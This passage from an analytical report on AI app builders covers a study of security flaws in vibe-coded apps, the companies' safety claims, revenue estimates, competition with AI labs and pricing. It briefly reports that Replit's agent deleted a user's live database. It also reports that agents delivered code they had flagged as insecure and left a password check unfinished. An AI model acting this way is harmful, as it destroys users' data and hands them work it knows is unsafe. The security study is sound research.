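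### Flaws in 182 of 200 apps

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 web apps they examined, or 91.0%. To build the sample, they searched GitHub for traces of Lovable and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web apps that anyone could visit, and the researchers chose the 200 from them at random.

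AI agents audited each app four times and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates and flaws that AI hadn't introduced, leaving 2,125 possible flaws. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried harmless attacks on the live site, which reduced the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then checked every remaining case and kept the 1,186 vulnerabilities that both judged exploitable. About two-thirds of these were rated high or critical.

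Access control flaws were the most common problem, affecting 64% of the apps. More than half of the vulnerabilities came from missing a security rule that the user never spelled out, such as checking permissions on the server. Others began as temporary shortcuts. In one app, the agent had left itself a note to add a password check later, and the live site logged in anyone who entered a registered email address.

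To find out what helps, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to the state it was in before the flaw appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. They tried eight set-ups, three times each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. These are the results for seven of them:

| Set-up | How often the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
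| Same, asking for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same, with security instructions built into the agent | 11.9% |
| Same, asking the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Same, with a stronger model | 26.2% |
| Same, with a weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request, mid-range model | 45.7% |

Adding a few words about production to the request cut the rate at which the flaw came back by more than half, while using a stronger model made no real difference. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it too literally and used less of its own judgment about security. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had identified the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

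The study didn't search for Replit, Bolt, v0 or Cursor, so it doesn't compare the five products. It doesn't rank Lovable against Claude Code either, though it found similarly high rates in both groups. All the apps had public code on GitHub, so private business apps may differ. Still, the results suggest that a company can prevent many flaws by building security instructions into its agent, even if it doesn't run the database or the hosting.

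### Safety as a selling point

Replit was marketing its product as safe before its agent deleted Lemkin's data. An earlier blog post by Replit described its apps as "secure, by default", and Replit's *Built-In Security for every Stage* calls the product "The safest place for vibe coding". In May 2025, Replit added a scan for common security problems and previews of earlier versions of an app, but neither would have stopped an agent with access to live data from deleting it.

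In April 2026, Replit released an agent that looks for security flaws and repairs them (Sawers, 2026, *Replit launches "Security Agent" to scan and fix vulnerabilities in AI-built apps*). According to Lushbinary's *Replit Security Agent* (2026), it combines two established scanning tools with an AI model's own reading of the code.

Replit also offers penetration tests, in which software attacks an app to find its weaknesses. According to Plushcap's *Black-box pen tests on Replit*, the test runs on a private copy of the app and tries to get in both as a stranger and as an ordinary signed-in user. That makes it better suited to finding access-control faults than a scan that only reads code.

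Lovable sells a similar test through Aikido for $100. Lovable says Aikido's agents work on the live app, and according to its documentation, the buyer must first acknowledge a warning about database changes. Testing a copy looks safer for an app that already has customers.

Some of Replit's protection depends on settings that a beginner may never open. Replit checks every project for newly discovered flaws in the outside code the project uses, but automatic fixes and email alerts are off by default, according to Plushcap (2026). After a fix, the owner still has to publish the app again.

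In September 2026, Lovable's CEO, Anton Osika, answered critics of the security of AI-built software by saying "We're way past vibes". He also said that 300 McDonald's restaurants in the Nordic countries use a tool built on Lovable (Constantin, 2026, *We're way past vibes*). This shows that large companies trust the product, but it is little evidence that the apps are secure.

Little independent evidence supports the companies' claims. Tenzai found as many vulnerabilities in Replit's apps as in Cursor's, and neither Tenzai nor Deng and colleagues measured how many flaws Replit's or Lovable's paid tests catch. The evidence for Replit's separate databases is better. SaaStr, which had reason to be critical after losing data, concluded that they would have prevented the loss entirely.

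## Revenue figures, analysts' judgments and users' reports

Replit kept growing despite the deleted database and the middling test scores. In June 2025, the month before the deletion, its annualized revenue was about $106 million, according to Asplund in *Replit at $106M ARR*. Asplund (2026) estimates in *Replit passes $500M/year* that it was about $525 million by April 2026.

Annualized revenue is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can be far above what a fast-growing company took in over the past year. Asplund writes for Sacra, which sells research on private companies, and all the outside estimates below are Sacra's.

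| | Earlier annualized revenue | Latest annualized revenue | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | $150M, September 2025 (company) | $525M, April 2026 (estimate) | $9B, March 2026 |
| Lovable | $250M, end of 2025 (estimate) | $600M, September 2026 (company) | $13.3B, August 2026 |
| Cursor | | $500M, May 2025 (estimate) | $60B, August 2026, in its sale to SpaceX |
| Vercel, all products | $265M, September 2025 (estimate) | $340M, February 2026 (estimate) | $9.3B, September 2025 |
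| Bolt | | $40M, February 2025 (estimate) | $700M, by July 2025 |

The revenue figures for Cursor and Bolt are too old to rank against the others. Vercel's figure covers its whole hosting business, including customers who do not use v0.

Lovable's $600 million figure comes from its co-founder Fabian Hedin, whom Constantin (2026) quotes in *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*. Hedin called it simply revenue, but it is presumably annualized, like Lovable's earlier figures. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) gives the company's new valuation, which is double that of the previous December.

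Only Cursor has changed owners. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought it entirely with its own shares, and the merger took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

Replit and Lovable had almost the same revenue in spring 2026, with Lovable at $500 million in May. This weakens any claim that Replit's stack gives it a special advantage, although Lovable also had a built-in database and hosting by then.

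### The $1 billion target

Replit aims to reach $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. To get there from $525 million in April, it would have to grow about 8.4% a month, compounded, for eight months.

Sacra's estimates imply that Replit's revenue grew about 15% a month from December to April. At that pace, it would have passed $1 billion in September. But Lovable's growth slowed over the summer, with revenue rising 20% in the four months from May to September, or less than 5% a month. If Replit also grew 20% every four months from April, it would end the year at about $756 million.

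The starting point may also be too high. Sacra put Replit at $253 million in October 2025, a month after the company gave a figure of $150 million. Steady growth between Sacra's June and October estimates would have put September at about $200 million. Either the company was quoting a slightly old number or Sacra's estimates run high. If Sacra's estimates run high, Replit would have needed to grow by more than 8.4% a month.

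Masad said in 2026 that Replit was heading for a billion-dollar annual rate, according to AI Directory's *Replit CEO wants to stay independent amid sale talk*. With a few weeks of the year left, it is not yet clear whether the company will reach that rate.

### Two figures for 2024

Masad says Replit had $2.8 million in revenue in all of 2024, while Sacra gives a figure of $16 million. Most of the gap is because Sacra's figure is the annualized rate at the very end of the year, when sales were rising fast.

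That doesn't quite reconcile them. Asplund's *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY* gives a growth rate that implies annualized revenue of roughly $10 million in October 2024. If that rose to $16 million by December, Replit took in more than $3 million in those three months, which is more than Masad's total for the whole year.

Masad's $2.8 million may be Replit's yearly revenue rate before sales took off, rather than everything it earned in 2024. According to Sacra, Replit had about 15,000 paying customers in mid-2024, who spent an average of $192 a year, or about $2.9 million in total. Any claim about how many times Replit has multiplied its revenue depends heavily on the starting figure, since $525 million is about 188 times $2.8 million but about 33 times $16 million.

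### Does hosting keep customers?

Asplund of Sacra says the customers who stay with Replit are those who deploy internal apps, regardless of how much they code. Login and storage are built in, and non-engineers are less likely to move their apps to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Hosting is also more profitable than writing code, because Replit has to pay an AI company for the model that writes the code.

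Sacra estimates that Replit's gross margin rose from minus 14% in April 2025 to 23% that July. Masad has since said that it had been positive for more than a year. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, before costs such as research and marketing, so a positive margin does not mean that Replit makes a profit.

The argument is plausible, but the causation could be reversed, since a company that has already committed to Replit is more likely to deploy something there. Some customers may also stay because moving a database is a nuisance, which helps Replit's revenue but doesn't show that they are happy. Sacra sells its research to people interested in these companies and has no obvious reason to favour Replit, but its material on Replit includes interviews with Replit's product, engineering and finance staff.

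v0 provides a rough comparison. Asplund, in *$340M/year Heroku for Claude Code*, says it has lost app-building share to Lovable and Replit, even though it got far more features working than either in AfterQuery's test. Customers evidently choose on something other than how well the first build works. It could be the built-in database, which v0 lacks, but it could equally be marketing or price.

Vercel seems to see value in supplying more of the stack. It bought Better Auth, a login company, in July 2026, and is expanding into backend services.

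Replit has also started selling through Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces, which makes purchasing easier for large firms, and its agent now makes slides, videos and animations for office workers. Some of Replit's growth since 2025 may therefore have little to do with hosting apps.

### One tool or several

Acharya and Moore (2025) argue in *Batteries Included, Opinions Required* that app builders are complements, meaning that people who use one become more likely to pay for another. Both work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Replit, and investors do better if the market has room for several winners.

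Acharya and Moore compare the market for app builders to the market for AI models. In 2022, they write, people expected AI models to be interchangeable and to compete mainly on price. Instead the models specialized, and some subscriptions became more expensive. Acharya and Moore expect app builders to specialize in the same way, with some better for prototypes, some for personal software and some for apps that a team or the public will use. They place Replit among the tools for more complicated apps with substantial back ends.

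Similarweb measured web traffic over three months in 2025. Of the people who visited Replit, 82% visited none of the rival builders in the comparison, which included Lovable, Bolt and v0. The figure for Lovable was 74%. Nearly 21% of Bolt's users also visited Lovable.

This is better evidence that people are loyal to one builder than that they use several together. Most people visited only one, and the minority who visited two may have been comparing them before choosing. Replit's 82% is also hard to interpret because many of its visitors were students learning to code, who had no reason to look at Lovable.

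The comparison also leaves out Cursor. Sacra says engineering teams prefer Cursor, while Replit attracts people in marketing and sales operations who build tools that their engineers have no time for. Someone could start an app on Replit, export the code and hand it to a developer who continues in Cursor, and Similarweb's data would count the first person as loyal to Replit. This handoff from an app builder to an editor is the clearest way two of these products could complement each other, but the traffic figures cannot detect it.

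### Competition from the AI labs

The companies that make the models also sell coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. If these can build a whole app, customers may not need Replit or Lovable, which would benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* described Anthropic customers who feared the company's power and its launch of apps that compete with theirs.

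The investor Mark Cuban disagrees. He argued at a conference in Paris in July that app builders can compete because they bundle services that a model alone lacks and hold their customers' data. Lovable's Osika added that founders can now incorporate a company and set up payments inside Lovable. Constantin (2026) notes in *Mark Cuban* that Cuban is an investor in Lovable.

Sacra's figures on Vercel seem at first to favour the labs. AI agents started fewer than 3% of deployments to Vercel in late 2025 and more than half by June 2026. In April, Claude Code accounted for 75% of the agents' deployments, and v0 and Lovable together for 6%.

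But Replit and Lovable host their customers' apps themselves, so most apps built with them never reach Vercel. The low share is more informative about v0, which normally publishes there. The share also measures deployments rather than apps, so a developer who updates one site ten times a day counts for more than a shop owner who publishes once.

The figures do show that Claude Code has become very popular among people who use a separate host. Many of them are probably developers, which makes Claude Code a more immediate threat to Cursor and v0 than to Replit. Replit's estimated revenue rose by 75% in the four months to April, while Claude Code was becoming dominant on Vercel. That fits Cuban's view so far, but the view would face a harder test if a lab added a database and one-click publishing.

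Replit is also moving into the AI labs' markets, where its tools for slides and office work compete with Anthropic's Claude Cowork as well as Codex.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Replit depends on the same labs for its models. In August 2026 it launched Free Mode, which runs only on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model. Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, told Forlini (*Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*, 2026) that an 80% price cut by OpenAI on 30 July had made it possible. Replit launched Free Mode less than three weeks after the cut, and a price rise could make it expensive to keep just as quickly.

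In October, Masad said that Replit's work with Anthropic was over and that OpenAI's models consistently gave better results for vibe coding. But according to the German report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026), insiders said the cooperation continued.

Replit's status page supports the insiders' claim that Anthropic's models remained available, though it does not show what happened to the partnership. On 2 December the page reported a fault with the models, which Pingoru's *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026) lists as affecting Replit Agent, so customers could evidently still use them.

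Ownership can affect a coding tool's supply of models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to end its direct agreement to supply Cursor with models, effective 12 November 2026. Popular AI (2026) explained in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that developers might still be able to use OpenAI's models with their own API keys, but that some of Cursor's most convenient features would not work that way.

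There was a precedent in June 2025, when Anthropic cut the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude, mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude ..." as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

This gives Replit a practical reason to stay independent. Masad says it will try to, though he hasn't ruled out a sale. An independent Replit can buy from any lab and move work between models, using tests such as its own ViBench to choose. If OpenAI bought it, Anthropic might well stop supplying it. Even if Replit stays independent, a lab can still raise its prices or decide that Replit has become too direct a competitor.

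Replit also needs Apple's cooperation. The two companies have been in a dispute over updates to Replit's App Store app. Apple objects to apps that download new code after approval, but Masad called Apple's explanation a lie.

### What customers pay

At launch, Free Mode required a subscription, at $20 a month for the Core plan or $100 for Pro. It lets subscribers chat, plan and do simple jobs without using the budget included in their subscription. For harder work, the agent switches to a more powerful model, then returns to Free Mode as soon as it can.

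A week later, Replit extended automatic model choice to all users (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). They now start in Free Mode, and Replit notifies them when their work moves to a mode that can cost extra. They can refuse and stay in Free Mode, and Core and Pro customers can still pick a model by hand. Replit says that in its own tests the new system matched the quality of its earlier Max Mode at 65% lower cost. It does not say how much of the saving reaches customers.

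In August, the price tracker ChangeRadar's *Replit* page listed monthly credits of $20 to $25 on Core and $100 on Pro. The free Starter plan came with daily credits and allowed one published project.

Charging by use is reasonable for Replit because its own costs rise with every request, but it is awkward for customers who can't program. If a booking form stops working, its owner can't tell whether the repair needs the expensive model or how many attempts it will take. With the notice, the owner at least learns of the charge before the bill arrives.

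The subscription price is also a poor guide to what customers spend. In mid-2025 Replit had about 175,000 paying customers, and Sacra put their average spending at $575 a year, or $48 a month, more than twice the current price of Core. Large companies such as Coinbase, Zillow and Mercedes-Benz raise the average, so a typical individual probably paid less.

### What users report

Lovable's June 2026 report on its own users, summarized by Stan (2026) in *Lovable*, found that 80% of builders are non-technical and that 80% plan to make money from what they build. The first figure fits how Lovable markets itself. The second measures intentions, so it doesn't show how many apps have paying customers.

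Trials in which people compare finished apps don't rely on a company's account of its own customers. But the volunteers who put Replit's apps last in the trial by Ortiz and colleagues had not built the apps or paid for them, so the trial can't show whether Replit's customers are satisfied with the service.

Pingoru's outage records list several Replit faults in November 2026. Chat failed on mobile on 9 November, some apps failed to publish on the 13th, and on the 26th customers paid for upgrades that didn't activate. Without comparable records for Lovable, Bolt and v0, the list can't show that Replit is less reliable than they are.

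Individual complaints, such as Lemkin's posts about the lost database, can explain how something goes wrong but not how common the problem is. People choose whether to post a review, and someone with a deleted database or a surprising bill has more reason to do so than someone whose app works. Companies can also ask their happiest customers for testimonials, and products with more users tend to draw more complaints. An average star rating is affected by all of these factors, and often combines reviews of several versions of the agent. Comparing how often Replit and Lovable customers run into trouble would require a survey of a random sample of each, including those who have cancelled.
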